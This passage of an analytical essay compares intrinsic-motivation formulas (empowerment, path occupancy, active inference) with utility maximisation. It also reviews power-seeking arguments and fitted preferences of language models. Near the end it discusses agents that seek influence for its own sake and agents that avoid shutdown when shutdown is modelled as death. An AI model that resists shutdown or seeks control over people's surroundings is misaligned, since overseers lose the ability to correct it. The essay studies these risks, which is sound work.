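The corner also shows why the formula includes a maximum. An agent that chose each of the five actions equally often would stay in the corner three times in five, and its next observation would have an entropy of 1.37 bits. By choosing the two useful moves more often, the agent could make all three cells equally likely, which gives the full 1.58 bits. The agent need not behave that way, because the maximum describes only what it could do. In the usual design, it compares the states it can reach next and moves to the one with the highest empowerment, so it leaves the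 corner.

On a large grid, all cells away from the walls have the same one-step empowerment, so the agent has to look further ahead. It can reach 13 cells in two steps from the middle (3.70 bits) but only 6 from a corner (2.58 bits).

An agent's empowerment over several steps can exceed the sum of its empowerment at each step. Belikov gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether the two choices differed. If it has no memory of its first choice, its empowerment is zero at each step, because neither choice alone gives any information about the result. Over both steps together, its empowerment is 1 bit.

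Salge and colleagues tested empowerment in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where agents could rearrange their surroundings. Agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures. When there were hazards, an agent changed the world in ways that protected it and made more places accessible. Self-protection follows from the formula, since a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. To save time, empowerment was estimated from a random sample of action sequences, and this randomness led agents to different solutions. Salge and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

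Empowerment can be high just because something is easy to control, such as the switch with many settings. With 1,000 settings, the switch would give an agent log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits, of empowerment in a single step, more than four times as much as the centre of the grid. An agent can also gain empowerment by writing random symbols in a notebook, because anyone who reads the notebook later can work out what the agent did.

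Other agents can make the problem worse. If two agents take turns sending messages, and each has a fixed and different reply to every message, both fully control what they hear next. With eight possible messages, each agent gets 3 bits of empowerment per exchange, even if the messages mean nothing. The energy limits that Belikov proposes might also lead agents to stop answering one another.

With continuous actions, empowerment may have no upper limit. Suppose the next observation equals the agent's action plus some noise, and the actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the observation carries about 3.3 bits of information about the action. At 0.001 it carries about 10 bits, and the number of bits grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Larger actions have the same effect. Designers therefore have to limit the range of actions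 and add some noise, and these choices affect which states look empowering.

### Path occupancy

An agent with high empowerment has many options but need not use them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that agents aim to use as many of their options as possible. Under their maximum occupancy principle, reward is a means to exploration rather than its goal, so an animal eats in order to keep moving.

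At each step the agent receives an intrinsic reward of

r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s, a),

where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy gave to the action it took, p(s′|s, a) is the probability of the state that resulted, and α and β are weights. Rare actions and rare results earn more. The agent can't exploit this by repeating one rare action, because an action that it repeats is no longer rare. On average the two terms become entropies, and the value of a state is the expected sum

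V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ))].

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only the logarithm meets three conditions for measuring path occupancy: a rarer path must count for more, the measure must vary smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a two-step path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. For example, if the steps have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the path has a probability of 1/8, and its occupancy is −ln(1/8) = 2.08, the sum of 0.69 and 1.39. The proof justifies entropy as a measure of occupancy, but not the claim that agents do or should maximise it.

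In most of their simulations they set α to 1 and β to 0, so only the variety of actions counted. A place that always offers four available actions is worth ln 4 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so the place is worth 13.9 in total. A place that always offers two is worth 6.9. At a dead end the agent's only action is to do nothing, and ln 1 is 0, so it is worth 0.

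When each action has only one possible result, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. The table shows how many times an agent would choose a door to each kind of place for each time it chose a door to a dead end.

| Where the door leads | Value at γ = 0.9 | Choices per choice of the dead end | Value at γ = 0.5 | Choices per choice of the dead end |
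|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always four free actions | 13.9 | 262,144 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Always two free actions | 6.9 | 512 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Dead end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The far-sighted agent almost never enters the dead end, although it gets no reward for surviving. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 that had to choose between the first door and the last would enter the dead end one time in five.

Whether the agent avoids death depends on how the designer models death. Action entropy counts the available actions whether or not they do anything. If a dead agent could still press four buttons with no effect, the dead end would be worth 13.9, as much as the place with four free actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried a common variant that measures entropy relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. Under this variant, the best achievable value is zero in every state, including death, and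 the agent died very quickly.

In their first simulation, an agent lived in four connected rooms with 104 locations and food in one corner of each room. It could hold 100 units of energy, used one per step, and gained 10 at a food source. Over 50,000 steps, it regularly visited all four rooms, and it went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the rooms.

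They also built an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for reaching food. To make the comparison fairer, they had it act at random 45 per cent of the time, so that it survived as long as the path occupancy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source.

In a second simulation, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it around an obstacle. The path occupancy mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle to clear the way to the food, and it went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.

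Two further simulations involved more realistic movement. In one, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and failed if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The path occupancy agent swung the pole widely from side to side, while the survival agent held it nearly upright. In the other, a four-legged robot trained on action entropy alone had learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump after 3 million steps.

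The path occupancy agent was designed to maximise variety, so it unsurprisingly beat the others on this measure. More interestingly, it also behaved as though it had ordinary goals. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent in the four rooms a smaller energy store, it ate much more often. An observer who saw only that version might conclude that its goal was food, but with a large store it mostly ignored food.

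Empowerment agents in the same settings were much more predictable. An agent that looked five steps ahead alternated between the middle of a room, where it could reach many places, and nearby food. On the cart, an empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright because small pushes have large, predictable effects near that position. The agents behave differently because the empowerment formula rewards being able to reach many places, while the path occupancy formula rewards going to them.

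When β is above zero, path occupancy also rewards unpredictable results, so noise can attract the agent. In one version of the four rooms, every action in one room led to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they could not reliably get food without control over their movements.

The same term produced what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. An agent shared a space with a pet that moved at random, and could open or close the fence that confined the pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0 and nearly all the time with β at 1. Opening the fence gave the pet more places to go, which made the future less predictable. "Altruism" seems too strong a word, because the agent would do the same for anything that moved at random, such as a bouncing ball.

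### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the free energy principle. This principle holds that living things persist by limiting how surprising their observations are. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, the same quantity that a language model's training lowers. An agent can reduce surprise through perception, by changing its beliefs to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its predictions.

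To choose an action, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy. In Levine's notation, slightly simplified, the score of a plan π is

G(π) = Σ E[−ln g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

and lower is better. Here xₜ is an observation, zₜ is the state of the world that the agent can't see directly, and g is a goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations that the agent prefers. The first part is the preferred-outcome part, which penalises observations that are improbable under g. The second is the information-seeking part, which favours observations that will tell the agent something about the hidden state.

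Suppose an agent can sit by a fire or look out of a cold window. By the fire it will certainly feel warm and learn nothing. At the window it will learn whether the sky is cloudy or clear. It considers the two equally likely, so looking gives it ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

| Goal distribution | Score for the fire | Score for the window |
|---|---|---|
| Warm 0.6, clouds 0.2, clear sky 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92 |
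| Warm 0.4, clouds 0.3, clear sky 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 |

With the stronger preference for warmth, the agent stays by the fire. With the weaker one, it goes to the window. Once it knows the weather, looking again would provide no information, so the fire scores better.

If the information-seeking part of this score is removed, an agent that minimises the score maximises expected utility, with ln g(x) as the utility of each observation. Levine notes that an ordinary utility maximiser values information only if it will help later, which the agent can discover only by planning ahead. An active inference agent values information directly, which Levine describes as a substitute for such planning that needs less computation.

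In a well-known 2015 simulation by Friston and colleagues, an artificial rat could make two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm held food, and a cue at the foot of the maze showed which arm it was. Once the rat entered an arm, it could not leave. The rat went to the cue first and then to the food. However, a utility maximiser would do the same if it planned both moves and its utility depended only on where it ended up, so the simulation illustrates active inference but does not distinguish it from its main rival, utility maximisation.

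In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) says that the preferences represent the conditions an organism must maintain to survive, such as its body temperature. They are built into the agent rather than learned from reward. Evolution presumably supplied them in animals. In a computer model, a programmer chooses them, and Kiefer acknowledges that they then work much like an ordinary reward function. Some versions of the theory instead take the preferences from the same model that the agent uses for prediction.

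Preferences also help answer the best-known objection to the theory, which is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that a living thing's goal distribution gives a low probability to sitting in the dark without food, and that a dark room offers little information.

This reply also shows why critics call active inference unfalsifiable. A theorist can explain someone leaving the dark room by a preference for light or a search for information, and someone staying by a preference for darkness. The theorist has a lot of freedom in choosing these preferences because, as Levine points out, any bounded utility function over observations can be written as the logarithm of a goal distribution plus a constant. Friston has accepted that the free energy principle itself cannot be falsified, and compares it with the principle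 of stationary action in physics.

A particular model is easier to test if the theorist fixes the preferences in advance. The model in the second row of the table predicts that the agent will look out of the window even if the weather will never affect anything it does. If the agent stays by the fire, that model is wrong, though a defender could still attribute the failure to the choice of preferences and keep the general theory.

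Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who defend a rival theory, also tested agents that minimised expected free energy. In the four rooms, an agent with even a slight preference for food settled at a single food source. On the cart, an agent that looked 200 steps ahead and had no preference among the states in which it was alive avoided large angles. They proved that the best policy for an agent that minimises expected free energy is to take the same action every time it is in the same situation, unless several actions tie. If each action has only one possible result, and the agent looks indefinitely far ahead and has no preference among the states in which it is alive, it behaves exactly like an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives.

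Kiefer has two replies. The agents in these tests could see the whole state of their world, so they had nothing hidden to investigate. And fuller versions of active inference don't simply pick the plan with the best score. They choose a probability Q(π) for each plan by minimising

E[G(π)] − H(Q),

which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several plans. In the first row of the table, this agent would stay by the fire 60 per cent of the time and go to the window 40 per cent of the time. The reply answers the claim that active inference always makes behaviour rigid. It also means that two versions of the theory make different predictions from the same preferences, which gives its critics more to complain about.

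### Constrained entropy maximisation

Kiefer argues that all three proposals maximise entropy under some constraint. Empowerment fits this description most easily, because the mutual information in its formula equals H(A) − H(A|S′). The first term favours varied actions, and the second requires the resulting observation to reveal which action the agent took. In active inference, the agent keeps its choice of plans as varied as it can while favouring plans with good scores.

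Kiefer finds a constraint in how the path occupancy simulations treat death, although the formula contains only entropies and so looks like an exception. A dead agent in the simulations stays in one unchanging state forever, but a real body decays and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy. Suppose that at every step after death the world moved at random among 100 equally likely states. With β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, being dead would be worth ln 100 divided by 0.1, or about 46. Living in a predictable place with four free actions is worth only 13.9, so the agent should choose to die.

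According to Kiefer, path occupancy agents avoid this only because the designer has already separated the agent, with its set of actions, from everything else. The objection is strongest when β is above 0. When β is 0, as in most of the simulations, the entropy of a decaying body doesn't count, but the designer still has to decide that a dead agent has no actions to choose from.

The proposals also have direct mathematical links. A path occupancy agent with a negative β favours varied actions with predictable results, which is close to empowerment. Kiefer also cites a claim, from a paper Friston co-wrote, that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. A plan is risky to the extent that its likely observations differ from the preferred ones.

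The proposals can still lead to opposite behaviour. For example, suppose an agent has five actions in each of two rooms and can see which cell it ends up in. Each action leads to a different cell in the orderly room, while every action in the random room leads to any of the five cells with equal probability. The table gives the value of one step in nats, and higher is better in every row.

| What the agent maximises | Orderly room | Random room |
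|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.61 | 0 |
| Path occupancy, actions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Path occupancy, actions and states (α = 1, β = 1) | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| Information-seeking part of active inference, for a fixed plan | 0 | 1.61 |

An empowerment agent would go to the orderly room, where it has control. A path occupancy agent would be indifferent or would choose the random room, depending on β. An active inference agent with no preference among the cells would also choose the random room, because there it has something to find out after each move. The plans are not equally risky, so the special case in Friston's paper does not apply. When the agent has no preference among cells, a plan that could end in any of them matches its preferences better than one that is certain to end in a particular cell.

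The proposals differ in how they treat noise and in what the designer has to supply. Active inference needs a list of preferred observations, while empowerment and path occupancy don't, but their designer still has to choose the agent's actions, its sensors, how far ahead it looks and what happens when it dies. In the examples above, changing just one of these choices made an agent ignore food, settle in a noisy room or treat death as no worse than life.

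Kiefer concludes that exploration is at least as basic to agency as the pursuit of useful outcomes. The shared mathematics only weakly supports this, because the constraints determine most of what an agent does. The simulations do show that an agent can seek food and avoid danger without a reward for either, so observers can't infer from such behaviour that a designer rewarded it.

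## Whether intrinsic motivation differs from maximising utility

Agents built on curiosity, empowerment or path occupancy may have no task to complete, but each still has a quantity to maximise. On a deflationary view of intrinsic motivation, an intrinsic reward is therefore a number that follows an action, training uses it like any other reward, and the best policy is still the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Intrinsic" then indicates only who computes the reward, and a curious agent is a utility maximiser with an unusual utility function.

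Some definitions of intrinsic motivation do not conflict with this view. Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, distinguishes a system's own goals from goals that an outside entity gives it, and argues that machine learning relies too heavily on the latter. But programmers write the formula for a curiosity bonus just as they write the scoring rule for a game, so most curious agents also get their goals from outside.

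Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. Even if a program gave itself a point for every step it survived, the reward would be extrinsic, because the point would be worth the same whatever the policy.

This definition is harder to reconcile with the deflationary view. If the reward changes as the agent learns, or with the agent's own probabilities of acting, the same outcome can earn different rewards. Whether a utility function can still represent the agent depends on which inputs we allow the function to take.

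### Rooms that become less interesting

Consider an agent that earns a novelty bonus for entering a room, equal to one over the square root of its previous visits to that room. It has visited room A once and room B four times, so the bonus is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and it goes to A. Someone then locks B, and the agent keeps returning to A until it has been there nine times. When B reopens, the bonus for A has fallen to 0.33 while the bonus for B is still 0.5, so the agent chooses B. No utility function over the two rooms fits both choices, because A would need a higher utility than B for the first choice and a lower one for the second.

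A defender of the deflationary view can reply that people do this too. Someone who drinks a glass of water and declines the next one has not reversed a preference, because a drink when thirsty and a drink when full are different outcomes.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) apply the same idea to novelty. They add the visit counts to what the agent observes, much as the cleaning robot's designer could add its last turn to its state. Being in A after one visit and being in A after nine are then different states, each with a fixed reward.

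This restores an ordinary reward function but adds many more states. With ten rooms and counts from 0 to 9, the original ten states become up to 10 × 10¹⁰, or 100 billion. For a bonus based on prediction error, the state would have to include the weights of the network that makes the predictions. Creus Castanyer and colleagues guessed that neural networks would handle extra states better than a changing reward. In their experiments, which included mazes and three-dimensional navigation, agents explored better when they could observe the counts or a compact summary of similar information.

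A utility function over whole histories also fits the agent's two choices, since it can add up the bonuses along each history. But a function that can assign every history a different number could fit the opposite choices too. It predicts the switch to B only if we build in the rule that interest falls with the square root of the number of visits. That rule is the theory of curiosity we started with, so the utility function adds little to it.

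A trained network may also behave differently from what its training rewards would suggest. Suppose developers train a network with a novelty bonus, then freeze its weights and give it no visit counts or memory of where it has been. It will choose between rooms A and B with the same probabilities on its hundredth visit as on its first. A fixed utility function over rooms might then describe its behaviour quite well, although no such function described its training rewards. If the network takes visit counts as an input, its choices can keep changing after training ends.

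### Agents that value randomness

Entropy objectives are harder to reconcile with utility, because they conflict with the way expected utility treats gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is a weighted average, so it is linear in the probabilities. If an agent gives an apple and a banana a utility of 1 each, a coin flip between them must also be worth 1. An agent that adds the entropy of its choice gets a further

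−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = ln 2,

or about 0.69, by choosing at random. The flip is worth 1.69 to it, which is more than either fruit.

An entropy bonus breaks the independence axiom. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and a banana 0.9. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers the apple should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple either way to one that yields an apple or a banana. But the first flip is worth 1, while the second is worth 1.64, which is its average value of 0.95 plus an entropy bonus of 0.69. The agent chooses the second flip, so no assignment of utilities to the fruit can represent its preferences.

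In most of the path occupancy simulations, only the agent's own choices counted towards entropy. Such an agent gains 0.69 by choosing a fruit at random, but gains nothing if a machine flips a coin to choose for it, even though the probability of getting each fruit is the same. Its preferences are therefore not about lotteries over fruit, and the axioms hardly apply to it. A path occupancy agent that also values unpredictable results (β above zero) would prefer the machine's coin flip to a certain apple, which plainly violates independence.

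A trader could charge either agent a penny to draw again, and the agent might pay many times, since each new draw is worth up to 0.69 to it. The agent gets something it values each time, though the trade looks like a money pump if we assume that the agent cares only about fruit.

The same conflict appears in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy by its occupancy, roughly the fraction of time it spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its reward, so it is linear in the occupancies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes entropy as a strictly concave function of occupancy rather than a linear one, which means that a mixture of two different patterns of behaviour has higher entropy than the average of their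 separate entropies.

Zahavy and colleagues show that for some objectives of this kind, no fixed reward function has the same best policies. For example, if an agent chooses between two buttons and aims to vary its presses as much as possible, the best policy is to press each button half the time. If a designer gives the left button a higher reward, the best policy is to always press left. If the rewards are equal, pressing each button half the time is one of the best policies, but so is always pressing left, which has no variety.

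*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states the same limit for concave objectives in general. Researchers in this area call such objectives "utilities", but they are defined over patterns of behaviour rather than outcomes.

A reward that changes over time can produce behaviour that a fixed reward cannot. Zahavy and colleagues set up a game in which one algorithm sets the rewards and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises them. The reward for each of the two buttons is the negative logarithm of its share of past presses, leaving out a constant. After three presses of the left button and one of the right, the reward is 0.29 for left and 1.39 for right, so the agent presses right. Over time it divides its presses equally without needing to choose at random.

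Reward is enough to produce the behaviour for this class of objectives, as the paper's title claims. But each reward is maximised by pressing a single button, so an observer who knew only the current reward could not tell that the agent was aiming for variety.

A defender can still assign utilities to policies instead of outcomes. Pressing each button half the time gets 0.69, always pressing left gets 0, and the agent picks the policy with the highest number. This works, but it loses much of what makes von Neumann–Morgenstern utility informative. If we learn that someone is indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple, we can predict their choices in every other gamble on the apple, the banana and getting nothing. We can't infer the value of one policy from the number attached to another unless we know the formula that produced both. Assigning utilities to policies also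 allows an agent to prefer one policy to another even when they lead to the same results.

An observer might detect the difference in behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that with an entropy term, the best policy gives every action a probability above zero. If one of two actions is worth 5 less than the other and entropy has a weight of 1, the agent takes the worse action about 0.7 per cent of the time. An expected utility maximiser would never take it. Imperfect training could also cause occasional bad choices, so a better test is whether the agent will accept slightly worse options in order to have more of them, which an agent that merely makes mistakes has no reason to do.

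### Agents that choose their own goals

The rewards in these examples change, but the rule for computing them stays the same. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman considers agents that choose which reward function to pursue. Such an agent might choose the goal of reaching a certain place, then get a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It chooses its goals using what Gershman calls a subjective function, which depends on the agent's own state, including what it currently expects.

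His main example is expected prediction error. A prediction error compares what happens at one step with what the agent expected:

δ = r + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state),

where V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward. If we add up the discounted errors over the whole course of action, while holding the estimates fixed, the estimates for all the later states cancel. What remains is

U = V − V̂,

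the actual value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's present estimate of it. The table applies this to some invented goals.

| Goal | Actual value V | Agent's estimate V̂ | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a familiar maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| End of a new maze that the agent can solve | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A room that the agent cannot enter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of the new maze, once the agent knows the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

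Gershman's agent chooses the new maze, then stops choosing it once it has learned the route. An agent that chose goals by value would keep solving the familiar maze.

He also considers a mixture that weights value by α and expected prediction error by 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the new maze scores 0.44 at first and 0.12 once the agent knows it. The familiar maze scores 0.18 throughout, so the agent eventually goes back to it.

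Gershman's theory is difficult to apply because an agent that knew the actual value of a goal would already have corrected its estimate. The agent therefore has to predict which goals will turn out better than expected, perhaps from the kinds of goals that have done so before. Gershman acknowledges that he has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

Agents that pick their own rewards might also cheat by making everything rewarding. Expected prediction error prevents the simplest version of this, because an agent that expects reward everywhere is not surprised to get it. An agent could instead keep its errors large by learning slowly, but Gershman argues that this would reduce the value it obtains.

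This kind of agent can also be represented as maximising utility. Gershman himself points out that it is mathematically equivalent to an agent with a single, fixed reward function and a larger state. Theorists already do something similar when they treat an animal's hunger as part of its environment. The agent also never revises the rule by which it chooses goals. If it did, we would have to ask the same question about whatever guided the revision.

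Gershman's case for describing two levels is mainly practical. An agent that has settled on a goal can plan over far fewer states. It may also persist with a bad goal for too long, because it does not reconsider its goals at every step. People also persist with bad goals, which a model that recalculated one overall utility at each step would not predict.

While the goal stays fixed, V̂ is constant, so the policy with the highest U also has the highest V and the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser. Gershman cites an experiment by Chu and Schulz with 4- and 5-year-olds in a room with pencils attached to the wall. When the experimenters asked for a pencil, most children took one within easy reach. But when invited to play a game that involved getting a pencil, the children tended to jump for a higher one, which is an inefficient way to fetch a pencil but a good way to play a jumping game.

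Other evidence about people is mixed. They tend to choose tasks at which they are improving, and they usually prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. Both findings fit the expected prediction error theory. The theory also predicts that people will avoid information when their estimates are too optimistic and seek it when their estimates are too pessimistic. Unless experimenters measure those estimates separately, the theory can fit both avoiding and seeking information.

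### When each description predicts more

Since some utility function can represent each of these agents, we should choose the description that predicts more. A description in terms of intrinsic motivation predicts more than a fixed utility over outcomes such as rooms, food or points when the agent has no stable task reward, when its interest fades with learning, or when it prefers having options to obtaining any particular outcome.

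Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave a four-legged robot with no task reward a limited store of energy and put food in its arena. When the robot started far from the food, it went straight there. After eating, it made long, irregular excursions at quite different speeds. A utility function for food, fitted to the first part of the run, would have predicted that the robot would stay near the food. Adding hunger to the function would explain why the robot left, but not why it kept moving around.

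Fading interest lets us predict the agent's behaviour more exactly. If we know the visit counts and the bonus formula, we can predict when the agent in the two rooms will prefer B, even if it has never preferred B before. We could fit a fixed utility to its early choices, but we would have to replace it after the switch.

A preference for options is harder to identify, because an expected utility maximiser also keeps options open when it doesn't know which one it will need. An experimenter could remove this uncertainty by showing the agent that only one door will ever lead to anything it values. A utility maximiser would then give up nothing to keep the other doors open, but an empowerment agent would still give something up if those doors led to different observations.

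Describing an agent as intrinsically motivated adds nothing when developers use a temporary exploration bonus to help it learn a task. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that such bonuses start high and typically shrink with experience. If the task reward is 1 and the bonus on the Nth visit to a state is 0.1/√N, the bonus falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.001 on the ten-thousandth. By then, the task reward alone predicts nearly everything the agent will do.

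A small entropy bonus that stays constant may make just as little difference. If two actions differ in value by 1 and entropy has a weight of 0.1, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices.

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* points out one exception, which is that a bonus can persist in the agent's value estimates after the agent stops receiving it. An agent might therefore keep returning to a place that was once new, and an observer who knew only the task reward would not understand why.

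### Influence as a means and as an end

Some people hope that agents motivated by curiosity or variety will avoid the dangers associated with utility maximisers. Omohundro and others have argued that almost any goal gives a maximiser a reason to survive, acquire resources and gain power. An agent that isn't trying to bring about one particular outcome might seem less likely to pursue these things.

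In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how far the argument holds for expected utility maximisers. He models an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals by drawing the agent's utility function at random. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

Suppose one path leads to a choice between an apple and a banana, and another leads only to an apple. Half of the agents with random preferences will like bananas more and take the path with the choice. The other half will be indifferent between the paths, since they can get an apple either way, and Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random. Three in four agents will therefore take the path that gives them more power.

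Tarsney proves results for four definitions of power, given here in simplified form.

| What makes one path more powerful than another | What a random agent will do |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other path offers, and more | It is more likely to take the powerful path |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | It is practically certain to take the powerful path |
| It offers more lotteries once we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to take the powerful path |
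| It extends the range in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to take the powerful path |

These results support some of Omohundro's claims. An agent that survives usually has at least the choice to do nothing, while an agent that no longer exists has no choices. Free information cannot reduce an agent's choices, because the agent can ignore it.

However, many pairs of options have no ranking under any of these definitions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome and then gives the other nine equal chances. Another lets it make its favourite outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so the favourite has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each.

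| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the path that protects it against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please chooses the path with a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the paths by power predicts both choices.

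The prediction is firmer for an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would want that much power, unless they had to give up a lot to gain it or their prospects were already good. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative in a world where many agents hold power and none can come close to controlling everything.

In this picture, an agent wants power only as a means, so it can reach a point where it wants no more. A maximiser that wants an apple, and is certain to get one, won't pay for the option of a banana. An empowerment agent might pay, because it values the option itself. Replacing the maximiser's goal with empowerment therefore removes the danger that the agent will pursue some strange outcome regardless of the consequences, but it makes influence the goal. Tarsney largely sets aside preferences of this kind.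 He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an empowerment agent, because its designer chose to make it attracted to power.

The danger depends on what the agent can influence and observe. The switch with many settings might be enough to occupy one agent, but the same formula could lead an agent with better sensors and a longer horizon to seek control of other people's surroundings. Designers can limit the sensors and the horizon, but the formula doesn't limit how much control the agent seeks.

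Path occupancy agents don't value influence for its own sake, but if the designer represents shutdown as a dead end, a far-sighted agent will avoid it as it avoids death. Such an agent has no reason to turn everything into a single product, but its varied behaviour includes harmful actions. Harm to others lowers its score only if that harm reduces the variety of the agent's own future.

An agent that chooses its goals by expected prediction error is an ordinary maximiser while it pursues each goal, so it has the usual reasons to gain power, even though it might seem safer because it drops each goal once it has learned to achieve it. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change. But an agent that expects to adopt new goals, cares about achieving them and doesn't yet know what they will be has an additional reason to acquire resources that would help with almost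 any goal.

None of these agents necessarily gains power at others' expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and will not give way. An empowerment agent could come into conflict with others even if it didn't care which toppings anyone ate, because it would still lose influence whenever someone else's choice prevailed.

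## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function that guides what they do

Nobody writes a formula for a language model's preferences, as the designer of a curious agent does for its intrinsic reward, so researchers have tried to infer one by giving models many choices and fitting a utility function to their answers. Even a function that fits closely might fail to predict the model's choices in new cases, and it might not affect what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

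### Ranking outcomes in pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. This gave, for each pair, a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

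They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². Each time the language model compares x with y, it is as if it drew a fresh utility for each and chose the larger. The probability of choosing x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

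where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives A an 84 per cent chance of being chosen over B, B an 84 per cent chance of being chosen over C, and A a 98 per cent chance of being chosen over C. If A and B each had a variance of 2, A would be chosen over B only 69 per cent of the time. If a language model usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of means would fit its choices. For 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 numbers to adjust, a mean and a variance for each outcome, to fit choices between 124,750 pairs, so a good fit is not guaranteed.

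Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. When they left some comparisons out of the fitting, the fitted utilities predicted more accurately which outcome a larger model would choose more often. Larger models also made more decisive choices and produced fewer cycles, the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. A model that flipped a fair coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

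They also tested gambles. An expected utility maximiser would value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As models grew, the fitted utilities of lotteries came closer to this average, even when the prompt left out the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual Democratic candidates winning.

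Another test used 20 short scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models' rankings of the starting situations more closely matched how likely each was to end well. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models drew on some knowledge of cause and effect.

These findings count against the idea that a model's answers are a random collection of opinions, but they are weaker evidence that its preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap, which Thornley illustrated with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It might choose each option half the time whether it was indifferent or had a preferential gap. To tell which, an experimenter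 would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the choices shifted.

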